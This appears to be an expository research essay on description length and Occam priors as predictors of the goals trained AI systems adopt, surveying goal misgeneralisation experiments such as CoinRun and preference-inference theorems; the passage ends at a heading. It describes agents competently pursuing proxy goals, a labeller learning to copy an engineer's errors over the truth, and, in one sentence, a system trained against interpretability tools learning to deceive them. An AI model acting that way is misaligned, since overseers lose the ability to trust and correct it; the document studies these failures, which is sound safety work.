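# Description length and Occam priors as predictors of the goals a trained system adopts

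## Description length, Occam priors and goals

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation of a set of data is the one that permits the shortest complete record of the data, where the record includes the explanation itself. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and statisticians use it to decide, for instance, how many terms a fitted curve should have. An Occam prior expresses the same preference as a probability distribution over hypotheses that gives shorter ones more weight before any data arrive.

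AI safety researchers have also used both ideas to try to predict a trained system's goals. A system trained on examples or rewards meets only a sample of the situations it will later face, and many different goals may explain its success in that sample. If training tends to produce systems whose goals have short descriptions, description length can be used to predict which goal a system will pursue in other situations. Judging such a prediction requires a little coding theory and a definition of "goal" that allows measurement.

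### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each item, and the item's description length is the number of bits in its codeword. Minimum description length (MDL) uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a message into codewords without separators. For example, writing a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11 gives a prefix code, but changing c to 01 would not, because 01 begins with 0, the codeword for a.

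Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all binary strings are gone. In general a codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^−L of the available strings. The fractions cannot overlap, so they add up to at most one, which is the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

The code for a, b and c uses up 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4, the whole budget.

Every prefix code defines a probability distribution P(x) = 2^−L(x), where L(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x, because these values are positive and sum to at most one. If the sum is less than one, some probability is left over. Conversely, every distribution P has a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole bit. Grünwald (2004) calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, and drops the rounding from then on,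 as most work in the field does. An outcome with probability 1/2 gets a one-bit codeword, and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 gets a ten-bit codeword. If outcomes occur with the frequencies P, no other code has a shorter average length.

The scarcity of short codewords also explains why compression counts as evidence. Under any code, at most a fraction 2^−k of binary sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million, so a saving that large points to a real pattern. This argument requires fixing the code before seeing the data, because a code designed afterwards can always write the observed sequence as a single 1.

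### The two-part criterion

The number of digits it takes to write down a time series depends on the model that one assumes to have generated it. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed to turn this around and choose the model that makes the number smallest. In the simplest version, a two-part code, the sender transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of that hypothesis. The criterion is to minimise

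L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data once the receiver knows the hypothesis. When H assigns probabilities to data, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes improbable take many bits to send.

Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A straight line through scattered points has few coefficients to state but leaves large deviations, which the second part of the message must record. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no deviations to record, but it needs one coefficient per point. The total message is usually shortest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. Coefficients are real numbers and could be stated to any number of digits, but Rissanen's analysis showed that with n data points the best precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits per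 coefficient, or five bits each when n is 1,000.

The criterion has an exact counterpart in Bayesian statistics. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. If the prior is 2^−L(H), an Occam prior, this product is 2^−L(H) × P(D|H), and its negative base-2 logarithm is L(H) + L(D|H). The hypothesis with the shortest total length therefore has the highest posterior probability, and each bit by which one hypothesis is shorter than another doubles the odds in its favour. Choosing a code for hypotheses also means choosing a prior over them, so which of two hypotheses is simpler depends on the language in which they are written.

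Many MDL theorists do not consider MDL a branch of Bayesian statistics. Grünwald treats the numbers 2^−L(H) as tools for producing short messages, which need not represent anyone's beliefs. Later versions of MDL also drop the separate message for the hypothesis. Prequential codes, for example, encode each data point using a predictor trained on the earlier ones. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the modern theory as an extension of both Bayesian and penalised-likelihood methods, with more general "luckiness functions" in place of priors. Predicting a trained system's goals, however, requires a separate description length for each candidate goal, which the two-part code of 1978 provides.

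### A worked example

Suppose a task has yes-or-no labels and two rules compete to explain them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, discuss a suitable case, the sorting of photographs into water birds and land birds. Rule A goes by whether the background shows water. Rule B goes by the anatomy of the bird. Let A cost 20 bits to state, including a note of its error rate, and let it err on 5% of the labels. Let B cost 120 bits and never err. (These numbers are invented.)

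Under A, a label that agrees with the rule has probability 0.95 and takes −log₂ 0.95 = 0.074 bits to encode. A label that disagrees has probability 0.05 and takes 4.32 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.286 bits per label. Under B, every label has probability one and takes zero bits. A single exception would then need infinitely many bits, so working codes always reserve a little probability for errors. A third option is to use no rule and list the labels at one bit each.

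| Number of labels | Rule A (bits) | Rule B (bits) | Plain list (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 120 | 20 |
| 200 | 77 | 120 | 200 |
| 349 | 120 | 120 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 306 | 120 | 1,000 |

With 20 labels no rule is worth stating. With 200 the flawed rule A gives the shortest message, and with 1,000 the exact rule B does. The change comes where the two totals are equal, 20 + 0.286N = 120, which gives N of about 349. In general, if d is the average data cost per example,

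N* = (L(B) − L(A)) / (d_A − d_B)

that is, the difference in hypothesis cost divided by the difference in data cost per example. Marty and colleagues derive the general form of the trade-off, in which each hypothesis has a fixed cost plus N times an expected cost per example. The totals are straight lines in N, and a hypothesis with a higher starting point but a gentler slope must eventually come out ahead.

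The crossover depends on how often rule A errs. If A erred on 1% of labels instead of 5%, encoding its errors would take 0.081 bits per label, and the crossover would move from 349 labels to about 1,240. At one error in a thousand, it would move to nearly 8,800. A shortcut that almost always works can thus remain the shortest explanation of a very large data set. Even at the 5% error rate, A's total description is about 43 bits shorter at 200 labels, which corresponds to Bayesian odds of about seven trillion to one in its favour. Those odds come from the prior, which began at 2^100 to one, and the ten or so errors in the data have so far only reduced them.

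### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The lengths of 20 and 120 bits depend on the language used to write the rules, and the most general choice is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 has a very low complexity, since one line of code prints it. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the sequence, because it has to contain the sequence. Two well-known defects of Kolmogorov complexity are that no program can compute it for every object and that its value depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits the second defect by showing that changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed constant,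 but Grünwald points out that for small samples the constant can decide which hypothesis wins. Practical MDL therefore uses narrower codes in which the shortest description can be found.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prior gives each sequence the probability that a universal machine's output begins with it when the machine's program is a series of random coin flips. A given program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L, so a sequence is probable if it has short programs or a great many longer ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the same prior can be written as a weighted average over a very broad class of hypotheses, and that this limits how much worse it can predict than any one of them. If a hypothesis has weight w, encoding a sequence of any length using the average's predictions takes at most −log₂ w bits more than using that hypothesis's predictions. For a hypothesis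 with weight 2^−120, the excess is never more than 120 bits. The obstacle is again computation, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

### What counts as a goal

A system's goal is the target that best explains its choices across situations. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open how the system works inside. It also makes attributing a goal a question of description length, which Orseau, McGill and Legg worked out in detail in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare two ways to describe a system. A device description states directly which output follows which input. An agent description states a function that the system optimises and derives the outputs from it.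 Orseau and colleagues give both kinds equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to judge between them from the observed actions.

In their informal examples, Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a goal of reaching the ground, which does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is better described by its goal, because winning at go takes only a few words to state, while a mechanical description consists mostly of a huge list of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case.

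In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, an object moves about a small grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device chooses one of four moves in each of 24 contexts, so describing one deterministic device takes 48 bits, whereas naming one of the four balloons as a goal takes two. The comparison is biased towards goals because the two bits do not include the machinery for planning a route to the balloon. Orseau and colleagues note that, under some priors, leaving out the bits for planning could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest counting a goal's bits twice to compensate. Even so, the number of bits needed to name a goal is different from the number needed to specify a system that pursues it.

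In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) apply this framework to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They infer a trained agent's goal by multiplying the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the agent's actions given that function. Expressed in bits, this is the same two-part criterion, with the goal as the hypothesis and the actions as the data.

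In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether real agents have preferences compact enough for such a treatment. They trained agents to find particular coloured shapes in mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They fitted a single score for each of the 24 objects on three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Training had not required the agents to rank pairs of objects consistently, so the result supports describing them by goals, though in a very simple world.

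Such an attribution can establish only a good fit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no measure of it is objective, because each reflects only how well a formal model matches a system. A match may be enough for forecasting if it persists in new situations. However, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how far an agent's past behaviour can determine its behaviour in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides its choices.

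The intended goal is the one designers mean a system to acquire, and a proxy goal is a different goal that earns about the same reward during training. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal out of distribution, meaning under conditions that the training data did not sample. In the best-known case, an agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and ignored the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent, and warns that better planning can fix the incompetence but make the pursuit of a wrong goal worse.

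### Three claims about short hypotheses

The advice to prefer short hypotheses conflates three claims. The first is that choosing short hypotheses is a good policy for anyone who draws inferences from limited data. The second is that short hypotheses tend to be true. The third is that trained networks settle on short hypotheses. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and only the third predicts which goals a trained system will adopt.

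The case for the policy rests on counting. Suppose a rule has a true error rate ε. It gets through N independent examples without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Now allow each rule H a chance of δ × 2^−L(H) of passing by luck. By the Kraft inequality these allowances add up to at most δ, however many rules there are. Solving for ε gives the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all N examples has an error rate of at most

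(L(H) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

With δ set at 0.01, a 120-bit rule that fits 1,000 labels has an error limit of 8.8%, and a 20-bit rule that fits them equally well has a limit of 1.8%. The shorter rule has the tighter guarantee, however complex the world is, because there are few short rules and it is unlikely that any of them would fit the labels well by accident.

Grünwald calls the preference for simple models a "strategy", which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. His tutorial gives the example of the exponential function, which no polynomial matches exactly. MDL chooses low-degree polynomials when there is little data and higher-degree ones as data accumulate, and the approximation keeps improving even though every hypothesis under consideration is false. But the strategy fails on some classification problems that Grünwald and John Langford constructed. In these problems, the true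 distribution is outside the set of hypotheses, and MDL keeps choosing needlessly complex models however much data it receives.

The claim that short hypotheses tend to be true is much stronger, and Grünwald denies that it is part of MDL. Someone who adopts 2^−L(H) as a degree of belief does make that claim. Sterkenburg argues convincingly that Solomonoff's theory does not justify it. The same family of predictors can be constructed from starting distributions that have no natural interpretation in terms of short programs, and the predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in the class. The proof does not evidently depend on simplicity. Even if the goals that designers intend were usually simple, it would not follow that training produces them.

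The claim that trained networks favour simple hypotheses is called simplicity bias. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce error or increase reward, and no step computes L(H). Marty and colleagues therefore treat the claim that the outcome resembles the choice of a two-part code as a hypothesis to test. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning holds at all for networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data. Sterkenburg cautions that any predictor favours whatever is short in some code, so the useful finding would be which code a network's preferences match and for what kind of data. Simplicity is also not the only proposed influence on which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended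 goal, and suggest that a proxy may be easier because its features are simpler or because it provides reward more often.

All the guarantees for the policy require future data to come from the same source as the training data. The error bound above assumes this, and Grünwald states the case against overfitting in the same terms. Goal misgeneralisation happens where this condition fails. Suppose a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to the same action in every situation that training samples. The training data then have the same description length under either goal, so the denominator of N* is zero, and no amount of further data of the same kind will reverse the ranking of the two goals. The shorter goal has the better error bound, though it may be wrong in every new situation. The two differ only in the description length of the goals themselves, and that difference affects what the system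 does only if training responds to it.

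## Listing the goals that fit the training data

A forecaster can use description length to rank only goals that someone has written down, so the first step is to list goals that would have earned about the same reward in training. If the system adopts a goal that is missing from the list, no later calculation will reveal it. The forecaster then looks for situations in which the listed goals call for different actions, because choosing between goals that always call for the same actions doesn't change the forecast of behaviour.

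### Where rival goals come from

One way to find candidate goals is to look for what stayed constant during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user usually met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange the kind of meeting the user prefers" fit the history about equally well. The two goals call for different actions when the pandemic arrives and the user asks for a video call. The training period also had cheap clean water in rich countries and no major world war. Nobody could list every such constant, so the forecaster has to guess which ones will change.

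Other candidate goals are steps toward the reward. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues built, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys therefore belonged on the list of candidate goals.

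Some goals differ only in the weights they give to the same features. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two choices that a user made. It assumes that the user scores flights by a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and night travel. The user's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so all three count against a flight. But the user took an expensive non-stop night flight both times, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices just as well. An assistant that learns these weights will seek out expensive night flights. A large region of possible weights fits the two choices, so the list has to include a family of goals with adjustable numbers, and the digits of those numbers add to the hypothesis's description length.

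The trained system may also end up with a goal that falls between two on the list. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where apples earned a point, collisions with monsters lost one, and shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them, so "always prefer shields" did about as well as "prefer shields while monsters remain". In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and went on collecting shields. It took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it shifted somewhat towards apples, so neither goal describes it exactly.

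### Goal-environment ambiguity

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a tie between goals. They represent a goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes, and an agent's behaviour as a policy, which determines how it chooses actions. Training samples situations from a set of distributions S. The training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another function Ũ if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies under every distribution in S. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U.

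Their lemma links this ambiguity to goal misgeneralisation. Suppose that a training method may output any agent that acts optimally for U on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may output an agent that pursues Ũ elsewhere. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for Ũ under every distribution. U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on the training distributions, so this agent is also optimal for U there, and the method may output it. Under the distribution where the functions diverge, the agent acts optimally for Ũ but scores very poorly on U.

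The proof is short because it assumes that the training method may output any successful agent. This assumption gives no reason to expect one goal over another, so the lemma can establish only that misgeneralisation is possible. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own account, and add that inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm, will typically make one outcome much more likely. An Occam prior is a proposal about what those biases are.

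Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. A system might learn to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgements. If the engineer never errs on the training examples, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" fit the training data equally well, but they lead to different labels on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, imitating the engineer earns more reward than giving the correct label, so the training data count against the intended goal.

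For forecasting, a proxy counts as fitting the training data even if it doesn't share all of the true goal's optimal policies. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a game level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose that two equally quick routes lead to a coin and the proxy favours the upper one. Both routes are optimal for the true goal, and only the upper one is optimal for the proxy. A system that takes the upper route still earns full reward, so no training signal will ever count against the proxy.

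When goals fit the training data equally well, describing the data takes the same number of bits under each goal. The forecast of which goal the system adopts therefore depends entirely on how many bits it takes to describe each goal, which the prior determines.

### CoinRun

The standard example of such a tie is CoinRun, the simple platform game in which the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained ignored a relocated coin. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth ten points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small networks that learned only this game, from scratch, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises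 in current systems.

At least three goals fit this training: reach the coin, move right, and reach the wall. The test, which put the coin at a random reachable spot, counts against "reach the coin". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate "move right" from "reach the wall". The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right".

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the learning. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had thus learned a different proxy from the component that chose the moves, and a list containing only "coin" and "right" would have omitted it.

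An agent that simply runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate must be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence of an interest in coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

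Counting collected coins is a weak test. An agent that Armstrong and colleagues had retrained to seek the coin collected 71.70% of coins, compared with 55.50% for random rightward movement. One collected coin therefore favours coin-seeking over random rightward movement by log₂(0.7170/0.5550), or 0.37 bits. What an agent does after passing a coin is much more informative.

Shah and colleagues replicated the failure with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, however, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

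Both groups then changed where the coin appeared in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the levels, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere. Training on 100,000 different arrangements of platforms and enemies had not had this effect, because none of them separated getting the coin from reaching the end.

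A proxy was more persistent in a related maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and these agents later went to the corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

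CoinRun is often cited as a case of simplicity bias. Armstrong and colleagues write that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data, but neither they nor the other two groups measured the description length of "move right" or "reach the coin" before or after training. Langosco and colleagues say only that moving right appears to be easier to learn. The experiments show that both goals fit the training data and which one the agents adopted, and an Occam prior is one of several possible explanations for that result.

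### How much evidence reverses a preference

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proxy "go right" is 4 bits shorter than the intended goal "get the coin". An Occam prior then favours the proxy by 2^4, or 16 to 1. Suppose also that 1% of training episodes separate the goals, and that in each of these the proxy gives the rewarded behaviour an eighth of the probability that the intended goal gives it. Each such episode adds 3 more bits to the proxy's total than to the intended goal's, an average of 0.03 bits per training episode. By the crossover formula, the totals are equal after 4/0.03, or about 133 episodes.

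However, the evidence arrives in discrete steps. After one separating episode, the odds still favor the proxy by 2 to 1, and after two they are 4 to 1 against it. The second separating episode occurs at episode 200 on average. A learner that followed the rule exactly would have only a 38% chance of switching by episode 133, and would need about 470 episodes to reach a 95% chance.

The table gives the average crossover for other values, still at 3 bits per separating episode.

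| Extra length of the intended goal | 0.1% of episodes separate the goals | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1,333 | 133 | 67 |
| 20 bits | 6,667 | 667 | 333 |
| 100 bits | 33,333 | 3,333 | 1,667 |

All of these crossovers come within the 100,000 levels that the CoinRun agents played.

The comparison with the measured CoinRun results can only be loose. If 2% of 100,000 levels have moved coins, an agent that runs right will collect perhaps half of those 2,000 coins by accident, which leaves about 1,000 levels that separate the goals. At 3 bits each, these levels would outweigh a difference of up to about 3,000 bits between the two descriptions, so an ideal two-part learner would almost certainly have switched. The large improvement at 2% agrees with this, but the further improvement at higher shares does not, because a learner that picks the shortest total switches once and then has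 nothing more to gain. Real training adjusts weights gradually and can produce an agent that turns aside for some coins and misses others. It is also unclear whether the unit of evidence should be a level, an episode or a time step, and the choice changes the totals by orders of magnitude.

The maze results could fit the same arithmetic. When the cheese is only a few squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner first loses little time, so each episode that distinguishes the two goals may count against the proxy by only a fraction of a bit. Nobody has measured that penalty, and a habit formed early in training would produce much the same behavior.

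Abdel Sadek and colleagues identify a different obstacle. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, with the return from each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the shortfall at which training stops improving the agent. They prove that if α is no greater than ε, training would accept some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. In the two-part calculation, enough episodes always reverse the choice, however rare the distinguishing ones are, but under this theorem extra episodes need not help unless they also lower ε. The theorem includes no model of inductive bias, so it shows only that training can accept a proxy-pursuing policy, not that it will.

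In CoinRun, training responded even to a loss of only around 1% of the available reward. That is how much an agent would have lost by ignoring the coin, since 2% of coins were moved and it would have collected about half of those by accident.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. An agent that pursues a proxy does worst where the proxy and the true goal disagree, so the adversary supplies more of those levels. In the example above, two episodes would be enough if every episode separated the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the optimum on this regret objective is within ε of the optimum on every mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained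 with current methods of this kind misgeneralised less often than agents trained on randomly sampled levels, but still did in some cases.

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to list the proxies in advance. However, the simulator must contain the separating levels, and the reward in them must be correct. The code-labelling system fails the second requirement because the engineer cannot judge the examples that matter.

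### When the whole policy is known

So far, a suitable level could always separate the rival goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a case in which no behaviour can separate them. They study how to infer human preferences from human actions, and they assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible state.

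"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) explains a person's policy π in two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem is that a compatible planner exists for every policy and every reward function, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

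An Occam prior does not necessarily exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity and give three degenerate pairs that are among the shortest available.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
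| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |

All three accounts reproduce the person's policy exactly. In the first, the person wants nothing. In the second, they want only to do whatever they do. In the third, they always do the worst thing possible by their own standards.

These degenerate pairs are short because each is little more than a copy of the policy. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function yields the policy π, so the shortest description of π is at most slightly longer than that of any compatible pair. A short program can also turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If each of these two steps adds 50 bits, every degenerate pair is within 100 bits of the shortest compatible pair, even if the policy itself takes a billion bits to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language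 c-reasonable if such constructions never add more than c bits.

Another construction reverses the sign of the true reward function. Given a pair (p, R), the planner −p negates whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. This planner produces the same policy from −R that p produces from R. The pair (−p, −R) has nearly the same length as the original, but it implies that the person hates everything they seem to like, so an assistant that acted on it would do great harm.

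Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be longer than the degenerate ones to show that an Occam prior would mislead. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. A reasonable pair has to record which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes those offers but does not mark them as errors. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what is rational, which suggests that identifying the errors requires information from outside the policy. Finally, a long search for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour has failed.

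A serious objection to the conjecture is that the true pair, though complex, may still be the shortest program for the policy, which is complex too. This could happen if a brain really does apply a planner to a reward function. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair inside their copy of the policy and would be slightly longer. Even a slight difference matters under an Occam prior, since 100 extra bits mean odds of 2^100 to one. The argument for the conjecture also seems to prove too much. One can "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

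The best reply is that the true pair must yield the list of mistakes as well as the policy, and no one knows a simple way to compute the mistakes from the policy. Whether this makes the true pair longer depends on how brains work, and is unsettled. One of the NeurIPS 2018 referees raised a related worry that the result in the submitted version depended on a constant that might be very large and on a strong assumption about complexity that the paper did not justify. The referee found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score. Either way, degenerate and sign-reversed pairs have nearly minimal length, so being the shortest, or close to it, does not guarantee that a pair is true.

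### What the theorem means for forecasts

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this situation with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes, but this does not matter in practice because either theory will serve. With preferences it does matter, because someone who wants to satisfy them will act differently depending on which set is correct.

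Forecasters of AI behaviour see only part of a system's policy. They infer a goal from that part and extrapolate, and this inference relies on assumptions about the planner. If they knew the entire policy, every compatible pair of planner and goal would give the same answers, and there would be nothing left to forecast. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the wall, for example, may be a competent agent with the goal of moving right, or a coin-seeking agent that never learned to turn round because no coin in training was ever behind it. Both accounts fit what it did, but they suggest different forecasts of what a little more training would change.

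Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about planners or rewards that no observation can supply. They argue that people must share many of these, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences from ordinary prediction, because the purpose of attributing them is to find out which to satisfy. For artificial agents, the assumptions can be quite simple. In their agents-and-devices method, Orseau, McGill and Legg assume from the start that the planner pursues its goal competently, with some random error, which excludes the degenerate pairs.

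Researchers can partly test the assumption that a system is competent. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they provisionally define capability as being able to learn the task quickly with a little tuning. In a retraining experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, their method derived two candidate reward functions from the agent's experience, and one bit of human feedback selected the one for collecting the coin. After 100,000 further time steps, 0.05% as many as in the original training, the agent went back for a coin in the same situation where the original agent had stayed at the wall. This suggests that the agent could easily learn to turn back and that its goal was the main problem. The company that owns the method ran the experiment, which covered only one game.

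Changing the measure of simplicity helps less. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does little to rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to the other two pairs, provided that planners can read the source code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest can divide the length between planner and reward function in any proportion.

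Evidence from inside a system can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to please him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would show which goal she has, because it would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

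This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the algorithm represent, and a neural network's variables are not labelled. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers training that depends on behaviour alone. They suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computation, as a topic for future work. Shah and colleagues warn that training against such methods might produce a system that deceives them too. Even without deception, a reading can mislead if it comes from the wrong component. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates indicated that the wall was the goal, but the agent ran through it.

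## Choosing the language in which goals are described

When goals fit the training data equally well, a forecaster using description length can compare them only by the lengths of their own descriptions, which depend on the language used. The forecaster therefore has to choose a language before measuring those lengths, and this choice can determine which goal they predict.

### Two languages that disagree

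Take the goals "move right" and "reach the coin" from CoinRun, and two small languages, invented here, for writing them down. Each language has eight words, so each word takes three bits. They share seven of the words:

- REACH turns an object into the goal of getting to it.
- BOTH picks out the object that has two given properties.
- YELLOW and ROUND are properties.
- MORE turns a quantity into the goal of increasing it.
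- COLUMN gives an object's horizontal position, counted from the left.
- PLAYER names the player's character.

The eighth word is RIGHT in the direction language, where it is a complete goal (to move right), and COIN in the coin language, where it names the coin. Every word takes a fixed number of arguments, so the expressions form a prefix code, and a reader can always tell where one ends. Suppose also that the level contains other yellow things and other round things, so a description of the coin needs both properties.

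| Goal | Direction language | Coin language |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | RIGHT (3 bits) | MORE COLUMN PLAYER (9 bits) |
| Reach the coin | REACH BOTH YELLOW ROUND (12 bits) | REACH COIN (6 bits) |

An Occam prior favours moving right by 512 to 1 in the direction language, where its description is 9 bits shorter, but favours reaching the coin by 8 to 1 in the coin language, where that description is 3 bits shorter. If 1% of training episodes distinguish the two goals, and each of these provides 3 bits of evidence against moving right, a forecaster who uses the direction language expects the proxy (moving right) to remain more probable for about 300 episodes, while one who uses the coin language expects the agent to seek the coin from the start. The two forecasters will never agree if no episode distinguishes the goals.

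Either language is defensible, depending on whether one thinks of the game in terms of its controls (the direction language) or its objects (the coin language).

### The invariance theorem

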